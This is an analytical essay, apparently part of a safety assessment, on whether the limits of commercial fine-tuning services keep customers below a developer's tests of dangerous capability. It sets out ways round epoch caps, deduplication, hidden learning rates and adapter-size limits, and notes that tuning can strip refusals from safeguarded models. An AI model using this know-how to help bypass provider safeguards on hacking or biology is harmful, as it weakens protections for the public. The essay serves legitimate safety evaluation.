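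Dangerous tasks tend to require broader skills. Breaking into a company's network, for example, requires finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it, noticing when something has gone wrong and trying another way. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the closest test of whether fine-tuning can make up for a weaker starting model on such tasks. Its researchers had every option that customers lack, but their tuned model still scored below the untuned o3 on most of the biology and hacking tests. The comparison covers only one pair of models from 2025, but it is encouraging for anyone who relies on the model list, since a customer with fewer options would presumably do no better from the same starting model.

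OpenAI's email suggests the same for ordinary work. If customers no longer need to fine-tune because newer models can do the job from a prompt, then those models already provide much of what fine-tuning used to add. But the email is mostly about following instructions and formats, and customers with unusual data may still need fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Those drawbacks would deter a business more than they would a determined attacker.

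Supervised fine-tuning can also remove some of a newer model's strengths. In 2025, Google Cloud advised customers using a tuned model to turn off its thinking (the reasoning it writes before it answers) or set it to the lowest level. The training examples contain only answers, so the model learns to skip the reasoning. Google said that limiting thinking could improve performance on the tuned task and reduce its cost. This seems reasonable for sorting comments but not for planning an experiment. Google Cloud's reinforcement fine-tuning avoids the problem because it can train the model with thinking set to high.

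A weaker model can also be better value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an untuned frontier model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, while a tuned small model solves it on 2% at a tenth of the price. A customer can make ten attempts with the small model for the cost of one with the frontier model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. This helps only if the customer can easily tell which attempt worked, as when a program either crashes or doesn't. Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base price for using tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards, which reduces the advantage but may not remove it. A test that gave each model the same number of attempts would not detect this advantage.

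### When the stronger model has safeguards

The comparison with untuned models works only if customers can use the stronger model's abilities. In the invented example, the developer released the newer model because its score of 65 was too low to be dangerous. OpenAI couldn't give that reason for releasing GPT-5.6, which it treats as High capability in hacking and biology and therefore sells with safeguards.

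Suppose a newer model would score 80 on a dangerous task without its safeguards, but an attacker can get only 30 out of it with them in place. An older model that scores 62 after fine-tuning and no longer refuses would be more useful to the attacker, despite being less capable. The right baseline for a dangerous task is therefore what a customer can get from the newer model, untuned and with its safeguards in place. Comparing only the two models' full abilities would underestimate what fine-tuning adds.

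That baseline also varies between customers, because providers sell less restricted versions of some models to approved organisations. Google Cloud offers versions of three Gemini 4 models for defensive security work, but only to customers on an approved list. It also sells verified organisations several Claude models without some of the usual limits on security tasks that could help attackers as well as defenders. An approved customer has less to gain from fine-tuning an older model, since it can use a newer one with fewer restrictions.

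The difference might matter for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September 2026, Google Cloud released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version that Google had trained further for cybersecurity, to approved customers only. Two months later, it opened the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash to supervised fine-tuning by customers in general. A customer who could train the ordinary model to match the Cyber version would have an ability that Google otherwise sells only to approved customers. The existence of Gemini 4 would be little reassurance if its safeguards blocked the same work. Google is well placed to check this by training the ordinary model through its own fine-tuning service, with data that a customer could plausibly collect, and comparing the result with the Cyber version.

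## What limits on epochs and learning rates cost the customer

When a developer and a customer train the same model, any gap between their results has to come from the settings, the adapter, the data or the provider's screening. A customer can adjust about three settings, compared with dozens for a researcher who holds the model's weights, but can make up for much of this by changing what goes in the training file.

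### What the customer can and can't set

OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* gives exact ranges for most settings, while Google Cloud gives mainly defaults. For supervised fine-tuning, customers have these options:

| Setting | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1 to 50 | No stated range; the default depends on the size of the dataset |
| Batch size | 1 to 256 | Not offered |
| Learning-rate multiplier | Any number above 0 | No stated range; the default is 1 |
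| Adapter size | Not offered | A choice of sizes |

All of these settings are optional. OpenAI picks values automatically if the customer leaves them blank, and Google Cloud recommends keeping the defaults for a first tuning job.

Other training methods add a few settings. In preference fine-tuning, OpenAI lets customers choose how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. In reinforcement fine-tuning, they can choose how much the model reasons and raise the computing power it uses to explore answers up to tenfold.

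Neither company lets customers choose the optimiser, which is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. Customers also can't set the schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate during a run, pick which layers of the model to train, or change the loss, which is the formula for the error that training reduces. They have to start from the finished model or their own tuned version of it, while the developer can start from an earlier checkpoint, such as one from before the model learned to refuse requests.

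### Finding a good learning rate without knowing the base rate

The learning rate can make a large difference to the results of fine-tuning. For *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained a small open-weight Llama model to answer in a conversational style. In one set of runs with 9,000 examples, 51% of the model's answers were conversational enough at a learning rate of 0.0001, 82% at 0.0002 and 97% at 0.001.

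Customers of a fine-tuning service don't know the actual learning rate, because they set only a multiplier on a base rate that the provider doesn't publish. When Marquardt and Brule fine-tuned two OpenAI models, they found no explanation of the multiplier in the company's documentation and left it at 1.

A customer can still find a good learning rate without knowing the base rate, by trying several multipliers and keeping the one that works best. The actual rate is the multiplier times the base rate, so if the service accepts any positive multiplier, the customer can reach any learning rate. Each try is a paid job, so hiding the base rate makes the search slower and more expensive, but it rules out very little unless the provider also secretly limits the rate.

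*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a search of this kind. The researchers used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o to translate legal text into formal logic. OpenAI's automatic settings included a learning-rate multiplier of 2, and the model showed early signs of overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). The researchers lowered the multiplier to 1.5 and then to 1, and increased the batch size. With either new configuration, one epoch was enough to improve on the untuned model.

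The best learning rate multiplier also seems to vary a lot. The value OpenAI chose here is at least ten times the top of Microsoft's suggested range of 0.02 to 0.2, although the two services may use different base rates. A study that uses only the default may therefore underestimate what a customer could achieve.

### FineTuneBench

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, November 2024) is the most direct test of what customers can teach a model through these services. Wu, Wu and Zou tried to teach facts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, and to Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash through Google Cloud's. All five models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but no one appears to have repeated the test on the models that customers can train today.

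The benchmark has 625 training questions and 1,075 test questions, in four sets. Two sets cover new facts. One draws on Associated Press articles from September 2024, and the other gives the weight, height, age, job, favourite colour and city of invented people with names like Falekefud Rabajevu. The other two sets replace something the model already knew. One covers real changes to medical guidelines, and the other renames functions in Scikit-Learn, a popular programming library.

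For the main results, Wu and colleagues wrote each fact as a single question and answer. They used a batch size of one and the default learning rate, and trained for up to 30 epochs on new facts and up to 20 on updated ones. They measured memorisation by asking the training questions again. To test whether the model could use a fact in another setting, they reworded the questions about new facts, turned the medical ones into short patient cases, and asked for working code with the new function names.

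| Model | News, same question | News, reworded | Invented people, reworded | Medical, patient case | Code, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 89% | 54% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 35% | 36% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 19% | 30% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 1% | 22% | 0% |

The GPT models memorised the new facts almost perfectly, and the Gemini models barely memorised any. The paper's main results are the average scores on the changed questions, which were 37% for new facts and 19% for updated ones. These averages include the two Gemini models. The three GPT models alone averaged about 60% and 25%.

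Even the GPT models did badly when a question required them to use a fact they had been taught. For example, after teaching a model the weight of an invented person called Zihipel, Wu and colleagues asked whether Zihipel weighs over 150 pounds. GPT-4o mini improved most on such questions, from 38% to 45%, or about ten more correct answers out of 150. These are yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would probably have scored about as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 63% to 54%. No model clearly improved on questions that compared two people, such as which was heavier.

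The models also gave memorised answers where they no longer applied. One model learned that the temperature at the start of a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees. When the researchers changed the year in the question to 2030, its answer was still 103.

### Restrictive services or hard-to-teach facts

Wu and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of the service from the difficulty of teaching facts by fine-tuning, so these results don't establish that fine-tuning services stop customers from adding knowledge. Wu and colleagues do raise that possibility, noting that customers have few settings to work with.

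The limit on epochs didn't constrain the researchers, who chose to stop at 30; OpenAI now allows 50. The GPT models had memorised the training questions within 10 to 20 epochs, but their scores on changed questions were still rising at 30, so a longer run might have helped somewhat. The researchers kept the default learning rate for the main runs, and saw no improvement when they tried other rates and batch sizes on a small scale. Most importantly, they had no unrestricted run on the same weights to compare with, which only OpenAI or Google could have provided.

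Experiments on open-weight models show that facts are hard to teach even without a provider's limits. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) trained three small models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs drawn from either recent biomedical articles or documents about energy and engineering. Full fine-tuning raised scores on reworded questions by only about 15 points on average, and LoRA by about 5. Full fine-tuning also lowered scores on five tests of general ability by an average of 28 points, and one model's score for following instructions fell from 71% to 9%. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) trained a Qwen model on industrial technical reports. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 42%, while LoRA changed it little.

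The comparison with FineTuneBench is rough because Shi and colleagues trained for only one epoch, on many more facts, and with models that were probably much smaller than GPT-4o. Still, their results make it plausible that the GPT models' trouble with reworded questions came mostly from fine-tuning itself.

The Gemini results need another explanation, because those models failed even to repeat their training answers. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) is the closest thing to a control. Its team, which included Google researchers, also fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash with LoRA. After 40 epochs of training on 259 Wikipedia articles, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered only 11% of questions about them. But both models learned well when taught 20 facts at a time as questions and answers, so they were able to learn facts through an adapter.

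Zhao and colleagues gave the models about 10,000 characters of text about each fact, compared with one short question and answer in Wu and colleagues' study. They also taught fewer facts at once in their most successful runs. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though they increased the data and the number of epochs in proportion.

FineTuneBench's thin data may therefore explain much of the Gemini failure. Google's default learning rate or adapter size might also have been wrong for the task. The starting checkpoint is another possible cause. After training on the invented people, the Gemini models mostly replied that no such person was known, and Wu and colleagues suggest that Google's fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the earlier training behind such replies. If so, a developer could get a better result by starting from a version without that training,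 but customers don't have that option.

Another team had somewhat more success with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (2025), they trained the model for 50 epochs on teaching material about 458 medical exam questions it had answered incorrectly. It then got between 37% and 44% of the questions right, depending on how they presented the material. Some of that gain is probably luck, since a model that misses a multiple-choice question once may get it right the next time.

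Outside researchers could measure the effect of a service's settings without help from a provider. They could train an open-weight model such as gpt-oss twice on the same data, once with only the options the service offers and once with every option available. No published study appears to have done this. Such an experiment wouldn't give an exact figure for a closed model, but it would be better evidence than a comparison between different models and datasets.

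### When the target is a style

A commercial service seems to work about as well as local training for changing a model's style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on the same 1,617 conversations, whose responses they had rewritten to sound warmer. They used LoRA on their own machines for four open-weight models and OpenAI's service for GPT-4o.

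GPT-4o's base learning rate was hidden, an inconvenience the researchers got around with a few trial runs. They settled on a multiplier of 0.25 to bring the rate close to the one they used locally. GPT-4o then became warmer during training in much the same way as the other four models. All five changed most in the first two epochs and little after that.

Marquardt and Brule found similar results. After five epochs on 9,000 examples, GPT-4o mini gave a conversational answer 97.8% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 97.6%, compared with 97.9% for the best configuration of the small Llama model they trained themselves. With only 100 examples, both OpenAI models exceeded 90%.

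These results show that customers can change how a model talks without full control of its training. They are much weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, because tone is easy to teach and a test on which every model scores about 98% can't reveal a difference that might appear on a harder task. The models also differed, so neither study compares restricted and unrestricted training of the same weights.

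### Why a cap on epochs limits little

A cap on epochs limits how often the model goes through the training file, but the customer can state the same fact in that file as often as it likes. The number of times the model sees a fact is:

exposures = epochs × rows that state the fact

In FineTuneBench, each fact had one row and the longest runs had 30 epochs, so the model was trained on each fact at most 30 times. If a provider allowed only three epochs, a customer could write 100 versions of each fact and reach 300 exposures.

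*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes teaching a Llama model 800 medical terms and their code numbers. The researchers wrote five versions of the prompt for each term, which gave 4,000 rows, and trained for up to 20 epochs, so the model saw each term up to 100 times.

Different wordings are probably also more useful than exact repetition. GPT-4o answered every news question in FineTuneBench correctly in its original form but only 56% after rewording, and training on several wordings is an obvious way to reduce that gap. A customer that can't easily reword its material can copy the rows instead. Copying each row 50 times has nearly the same effect as training for 50 epochs, except that the model sees the examples in a different order. A provider could delete exact copies, but the customer could get around that by changing each copy slightly.

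The limits on file size leave plenty of room for extra examples. For Gemini 2.5 models, Google Cloud allowed up to 10 million text examples in a file of up to 1 GB. The file size is usually the tighter limit, because 10 million examples would fit only if they averaged about 100 bytes each. At a more realistic 300 bytes, the file would hold about 3.3 million examples, enough for 33,000 facts with 100 versions of each. Google Cloud charges for the number of tokens in the file multiplied by the number of epochs, so adding new examples costs about the same as repeating existing ones for more epochs.

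Some services have had much tighter limits. The team that trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on medical questions could use at most 500 examples of 5,000 characters each, or 2.5 million characters in total. That is a lot for a few hundred facts but far too little for a large archive of technical documents. A limit on the total amount of data therefore restricts customers more than a limit on epochs does.

Customers can also use data to replace some of the settings they lack. Shi and colleagues reduced the damage to general ability from 28 points to 2.4 by adding a term to the loss that kept the model's responses to general instructions close to those of the original model as it learned new facts. Customers can't add that term, but the researchers also tried ordinary training on the original model's own answers to those instructions, and the damage was only 3.1 points. A customer could do something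 similar by collecting the model's answers to a few thousand general questions and adding them to the training file. It couldn't set the exact weight that Shi and colleagues gave those answers, but it could adjust how many it included.

### Training the same model again

A customer who reaches the limit for one job can train the resulting model further in another job. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* sets few conditions on doing so. The earlier supervised job must date from 11 July 2025 or later, and a customer who manages its own encryption keys must use the same key for both jobs. Google lists no maximum number of rounds.

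The customer can change the data, the number of epochs and the learning-rate multiplier for each job, and can start from any saved checkpoint. This gives back some control over the training schedule. For example, a customer could lower the multiplier with each new job, which roughly imitates a learning rate that falls during training.

A customer can also combine methods. Google Cloud's *Continuous tuning* allows reinforcement fine-tuning after supervised fine-tuning or an earlier round of reinforcement fine-tuning. If the model never solves a problem, the customer can train it on worked solutions until it occasionally succeeds, then use reinforcement fine-tuning with a grader to make it succeed more often.

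To restrict the total amount of training, a provider would have to count it across jobs. It could give each tuned model a training-token budget that covers every earlier round, and also limit the learning rate, since fewer updates at a higher rate can still change a model a great deal. The limits that OpenAI and Google publish apply to one job at a time, so a developer estimating how much its service restricts customers should assume that they can train for about as long as is useful, at a learning rate that works.

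## How much a small adapter can learn

Even when customers can train for as long as is useful, they usually can't change the model's own weights. The service instead trains an adapter, which has far fewer parameters than the model. Whether this lowers the best score a customer can reach depends mostly on how much new material the customer wants to teach the model.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. Each matrix turns a list of numbers that represents part of the text into another list, which the next part of the model uses. If the input list has d_in numbers and the output list has d_out, the matrix W contains d_in × d_out weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of them.

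LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction:

W′ = W + γBA

Here r is the adapter's rank, A is a matrix with r rows and d_in columns, B is a matrix with d_out rows and r columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The product BA has the same shape as W, so LoRA can add the two. Training changes only A and B, which together contain r(d_in + d_out) numbers.

A rank-1 adapter measures one feature of the input and adds one fixed pattern to the output, scaled by that measurement. A rank-16 adapter has 16 such pairs of feature and pattern. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

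For a matrix with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the numbers are:

| Method | Numbers trained | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 67,108,864 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 262,144 | 0.39% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 16,384 | 0.024% |

Despite these small shares, even a rank-1 correction can alter every number in the output by a large amount. Rank limits how many different kinds of correction the adapter can make, and this limit matters more when the customer is teaching many unrelated things.

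Adapters save providers money. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning for each pass over the data. One server can also hold a single copy of the model and many customers' adapters. Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes such a system, in which the server loads a customer's adapter along with the request and leaves the shared model unchanged. Because of these savings, providers will probably keep using adapters whether or not anyone counts on them for safety.

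### The sizes that Google allows

In December 2025, Google Cloud offered adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. The largest size for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Gemini 2.0 models was 8. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* listed the same range of 1 to 16 in August 2026, and an example reinforcement fine-tuning job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* uses size 16. The reference pages for Google's software also list a size of 32, but not which models accept it.

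Adapter size in Google's service probably means LoRA rank, because Google says its reinforcement fine-tuning trains a LoRA adapter, and powers of two from 1 to 32 are common choices of rank. Google's documents don't appear to confirm this. Google Cloud says only that the size "influences the number of trainable parameters" and that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time. If adapter size does mean rank, Google's range is low compared with most LoRA papers, which use ranks from 8 to 64.

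A customer might get past the size limit by running several jobs in a row. If the provider adds a new rank-16 adapter on top of the one from an earlier job, the combined correction can have a rank of up to 32, but if it continues training the same adapter, the rank stays at 16. Google doesn't appear to say which its continuous tuning does, although a developer writing a safety case could easily find out.

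### What OpenAI's service trains

OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its service trains adapters or the whole model, and two papers from 2025 disagree. Marquardt and Brule found no detailed explanation in OpenAI's documentation and assumed that the company uses LoRA to train and serve custom models efficiently. Ibrahim and colleagues write that OpenAI's service "performs full parameter fine-tuning", but give no source.

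OpenAI seems more likely to use LoRA than full fine-tuning, which would require it to store a separate copy of GPT-4o for every customer's model and load it whenever that customer sent a request. Microsoft's use of LoRA shows that the method works on many of the same models, but OpenAI's service may work differently.

The two papers don't settle how much a small adapter can learn, because both taught models a tone of voice, which even small adapters can learn. With adapters of only rank 8, Ibrahim and colleagues' four open-weight models learned the tone about as well as GPT-4o did. Marquardt and Brule tried ranks 32, 48 and 64 on their small Llama model. At each rank, with the best of their other settings, 97% to 98% of the model's answers were conversational.

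If OpenAI trains every weight, its customers face no adapter limit. An outsider assessing the upper-bound claim for OpenAI's service should therefore not assume that such a limit exists.

### Where adapters fell behind

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that a model can learn less with an adapter than with full fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B, a now very old open-weight model, on programming and mathematics. For each subject, they used one set of questions and answers and one much larger body of plain text. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for a good learning rate for each method.

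They tested programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school word problems. These were the best scores:

| Training material | Adapter, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths questions and answers, 103 million tokens | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Python code, up to 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 26.3% |
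| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3% | 29.3% |

The largest adapter matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning on the questions and answers. It fell behind on the plain text, and the gap grew with the amount of training. The adapter needed 20 billion tokens of Python to roughly match the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion.

Smaller adapters did much worse on programming. After four passes through the questions and answers, the rank-16 adapter scored 35.8% and the rank-64 adapter 41.7%. Rank 16 is the largest size that Google listed for the Gemini 2.5 models, so if size means rank, the rank-16 score is closest to what a customer would get. In maths, rank 64 was enough to score 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that maths problems written in English were closer than code to what the model had already learned.

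They also found that the changes made by full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than that of a typical adapter. This may explain some of the gap, but it doesn't show that the task needed such a high rank, because full fine-tuning can spread its changes over many directions, including ones that contribute little to the score.

### Where adapters kept up

Thinking Machines Lab studied when adapters match full fine-tuning. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and the other for reasoning. They tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate each time. They measured the models' error in predicting text rather than their scores on a test.

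High-rank adapters improved at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank. They kept improving with more training, but more slowly.

Thinking Machines Lab concludes that an adapter matches full fine-tuning under two conditions, the first being that it covers all the model's layers, especially those that hold most of the weights. An adapter with about 250 million trainable numbers on only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, did worse than one with about 240 million on the other main layers. Customers can't choose the layers, so a provider that adapted only the attention layers would restrict them more than the rank suggests.

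The second condition is that the adapter has room for the information in the data. Thinking Machines Lab offers two rules of thumb for estimating this. Neural networks can store about two bits of information per trained number, according to earlier research, and memorising ordinary text takes about one bit per token. An adapter should therefore have room for roughly two tokens of text per trained number.

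On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter covering all layers has about 700 million trainable numbers. Scaling this down to lower ranks gives the following estimates:

| Rank | Numbers trained | Text it could memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | About 5.5 million tokens |
| 16 | 44 million | About 88 million tokens |
| 256 | 700 million | About 1.4 billion tokens |

Llama-2-7B is similar in size, so Biderman and colleagues' experiments provide a rough check. The estimate correctly predicts that even a rank-256 adapter would do worse than full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens. But it also implies that a rank-16 adapter had just enough capacity for the 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, yet that adapter did much worse than full fine-tuning. The rule therefore seems to overestimate how much adapters can learn, at least for code. A network can store two bits per number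 after very long training, but an adapter's performance may suffer well before it is full.

Most customers' datasets are far below these limits. A thousand examples of 500 tokens each come to half a million tokens, less than a tenth of the estimate for rank 1. But the largest file Google accepts is 1 GB, which at about four bytes per token is 250 million tokens of text, nearly three times the estimate for rank 16. Gemini models are probably larger than Llama-3.1-8B, and an adapter of the same rank has more trainable numbers on a larger model, so the limits for Gemini may be higher.

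Training on a hundred rewordings of a fact uses much less of a small adapter's capacity than the token count suggests. Once the model has learned the first few versions, it can predict most of the rest, so they contain little new information. Rewording facts to get around a cap on epochs should therefore also work with a small adapter.

### New facts in small amounts

Some newer results don't fit this account. Shi et al. and *Industrial-Instruction* both report that their models learned far less through LoRA than through full fine-tuning.

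Limited capacity is unlikely to explain Shi and colleagues' result. If each of their 9,600 questions and answers had 50 tokens, the set would total 480,000 tokens, which should fit even in a very small adapter. The learning rate is a more likely cause. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in short runs. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent replication, also found a factor of about ten. In its supervised experiments, which trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 examples, LoRA matched full fine-tuning. An adapter trained for only one epoch at too low a learning rate might learn few facts, whatever its capacity.

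If this is the explanation, a customer could close much of the gap by raising the learning-rate multiplier and training for longer. Facts may also be harder to teach through an adapter for reasons that a count of bits doesn't capture. Researchers could test this by repeating Shi and colleagues' experiment with more epochs and a wide range of learning rates for both methods.

Adapters also tend to preserve more of a model's general ability than full fine-tuning does, which matters for tasks requiring several skills. After training on programming questions and answers, Biderman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and science, while the rank-64 adapter averaged 50.9%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found the same pattern even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, although adapters could cause more forgetting at high learning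 rates. A customer who wants a model to use new knowledge in a long, varied task may therefore lose less from the adapter limit than a narrow test would suggest.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so little room

In supervised fine-tuning, an example answer of 5,000 tokens might give the model thousands of bits of information to learn, whereas a right-or-wrong grade on the model's own answer in reinforcement fine-tuning provides at most one bit.

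Thinking Machines Lab makes this argument for policy-gradient methods, the common family of reinforcement learning algorithms that Google's service also uses. After each answer, the algorithm calculates an update:

update = (direction that makes this answer more likely) × (how much better than average it scored)

The model can calculate the direction from its own answer, without the grader. All the new information about how answers are graded is therefore in the second term, a single number. If that number can take K distinguishable values, one answer provides at most log₂ K bits. The limit is one bit for a grader with two possible marks and about ten bits for a grader with a thousand.

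In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, the grader supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for that model has nearly 3 million trainable numbers, which is more than enough capacity to store that information.

A customer's fine-tuning job would usually need even less capacity. Google suggests using dozens to a few hundred prompts for reinforcement fine-tuning, and the example in its *Quickstart* uses 16 answers per prompt and 15 epochs. With 300 prompts, those settings would produce 72,000 scored answers. Even if each score provided ten bits, they would total 720,000 bits, about an eighth of what a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could store.

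Experiments support the argument. On two sets of maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak score with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning, within the noise of the training. Thinking Machines Lab then trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on a larger and harder set. Adapters of different sizes progressed almost identically to full fine-tuning, and did about as well on competition problems that weren't in the training data. Both methods also led the model to write longer reasoning, check its work and go back to correct mistakes. The mlsquare project also found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning when there was little data.

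But counting bits doesn't prove that a small adapter will always be enough. An adapter might have the capacity to store all the information in the grader's scores but be unable to make the particular change that would raise the score. The comparison of layers shows that this can happen, because two adapters with nearly equal capacity learned at different rates. The bit-counting argument also covers only methods that learn from a final score. A method that trained the model to predict what happens after each action could extract far more information from the same attempt, and might need a larger adapter.

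The published tests also use fairly small models and maths problems with answers that a program can check. A long hacking task is different, since the model may have to take hundreds of actions before it gets a score. There seems to be no reason why learning such a task would require a larger adapter, because a longer attempt still produces only one score, but a direct test would be better evidence than this argument.

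If a developer relies mainly on reinforcement learning in its own test, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a limit on adapter size will do little to keep customers below the developer's score. Customers would still need suitable problems and a good grader.

### Which gains an adapter limit holds back

A limit on adapter size does almost nothing to stop a customer from removing refusals, changing a model's style or teaching it a format, because these changes need few examples and little new knowledge. It also does little to restrict reinforcement fine-tuning or supervised training on a few thousand worked solutions, provided the adapter covers the right layers and the customer finds a good learning rate.

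The limit matters most to a customer who wants to add a large body of unfamiliar material. An archive of 10,000 laboratory reports with 10,000 tokens each comes to 100 million tokens, or about 400 MB of text. It would fit in one file on Google's service, but it exceeds the rough estimate of capacity for a rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B. Biderman and colleagues' results suggest that the adapter would start to fall behind full fine-tuning even before reaching that estimate. Training on a programming language that the model barely knows could run into the same problem.

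A customer who knows which reports matter can avoid much of this limit by training on only those. The 500 most relevant reports would contain 5 million tokens, which might fit even in a rank-1 adapter. An expert can make that selection more easily than a novice, so the limit is weaker against the customers most able to misuse the material.

Many attempts can also make up for a smaller adapter, at least in programming. Biderman and colleagues gave the rank-256 model and the fully fine-tuned model up to 256 tries at each problem, with more randomness in the answers. Full fine-tuning did better with fewer than 64 tries, but the two were equal with more. A customer who can check answers automatically might therefore lose little from an adapter limit, although the experiment doesn't show whether this holds at rank 16.

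An adapter limit may make up for a developer's not having tested what its model could learn from a large body of text. Wallace and colleagues' score for gpt-oss, for example, doesn't include whatever further pre-training on hazardous biology documents would have added. If a closed model's testing had the same gap, customers limited to small adapters would find it hard to teach the model that much material. The developer could measure this protection by training on the same documents twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with the largest adapter it offers.

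## What customers' own data and graders can add

Premise 2 assumes that the developer has the material its customers train on and could build any grader they could build. If either assumption is false, customers may be able to exceed even the developer's best possible score.

### A private archive against a larger budget

A hypothetical company that has made industrial coatings for forty years has records of 50,000 test batches, with the recipe, the curing temperature and whether the coating cracked. Most of the batches failed, and the company published none of the results. An AI developer has a thousand times the company's computing budget, but it has only the published literature, which mostly describes coatings that worked.

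A model's developer and a customer could both train the model to predict which of two new recipes will crack, the developer on published literature and the customer on its own records. The developer can try every learning rate and change every weight, which helps the model learn more from the literature but can't teach it a pattern the literature doesn't contain. The customer has only three settings and a small adapter. If its records contain the pattern and the adapter has enough capacity to learn it, the customer's model will probably make better predictions.

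The archive also gives the company a grader. The model predicts the outcome of an old batch, and a few lines of code compare the prediction with the record. A developer without the archive would have to make the coatings and wait to see whether they cracked.

A customer can also use such records without fine-tuning, by having software find the relevant ones and put them in the prompt. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) reports that, on records of cloud-service failures, an untuned GPT-4 with examples in its prompt did about 25% better than a GPT-3 model tuned on 20,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same kind of help, did worse than the tuned model. A developer that tests a model without a customer's data may therefore underestimate what the customer can do with it, even without fine-tuning.

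### How a grader can take a model past any demonstration

Makora builds AI agents that write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) explain why it was hard for the company to find good examples for supervised fine-tuning. Experts' best kernels are mostly trade secrets. Makora could have generated any number of examples with a compiler, which translates ordinary code into kernels automatically, but a model trained to imitate the compiler would be unlikely to write faster code than the compiler.

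Makora used reinforcement fine-tuning instead. Each prompt gave the model an ordinary program to rewrite as a fast kernel. The service sampled several answers, and the grader ran each one, checked that its output matched the original program's, and timed it. The service repeats this cycle of sampling, grading and training until the data runs out or the customer stops the job. OpenAI saves a checkpoint each time it tests the model on the held-back prompts, and keeps the three highest-scoring checkpoints.

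In Makora's grader, a kernel that fails to run or gives the wrong output scores 0. A correct kernel that runs s times as fast as the compiler's version scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s))

A correct kernel that only matches the compiler's speed scores 0.55, one twice as fast scores 0.77, and one three times as fast scores 0.90. Nobody at Makora has to know how to write the fastest kernel, because the grader only has to check that a kernel is correct and measure its speed. If one of the model's attempts beats anything the customer could have written, training makes similar attempts more likely, and the next round of attempts comes from the updated model.

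Makora's results only partly support this. The tuned model's kernel was faster than the compiler's on 21.8% of problems, up from 14.8% before tuning. But the average speed of its correct kernels rose only from 0.73 to 0.81 times the compiler's, which is still slower. Tehrani and colleagues think this is partly because the grader gave little weight to speed, and partly because the tuned model solved harder problems that left less room for improvement.

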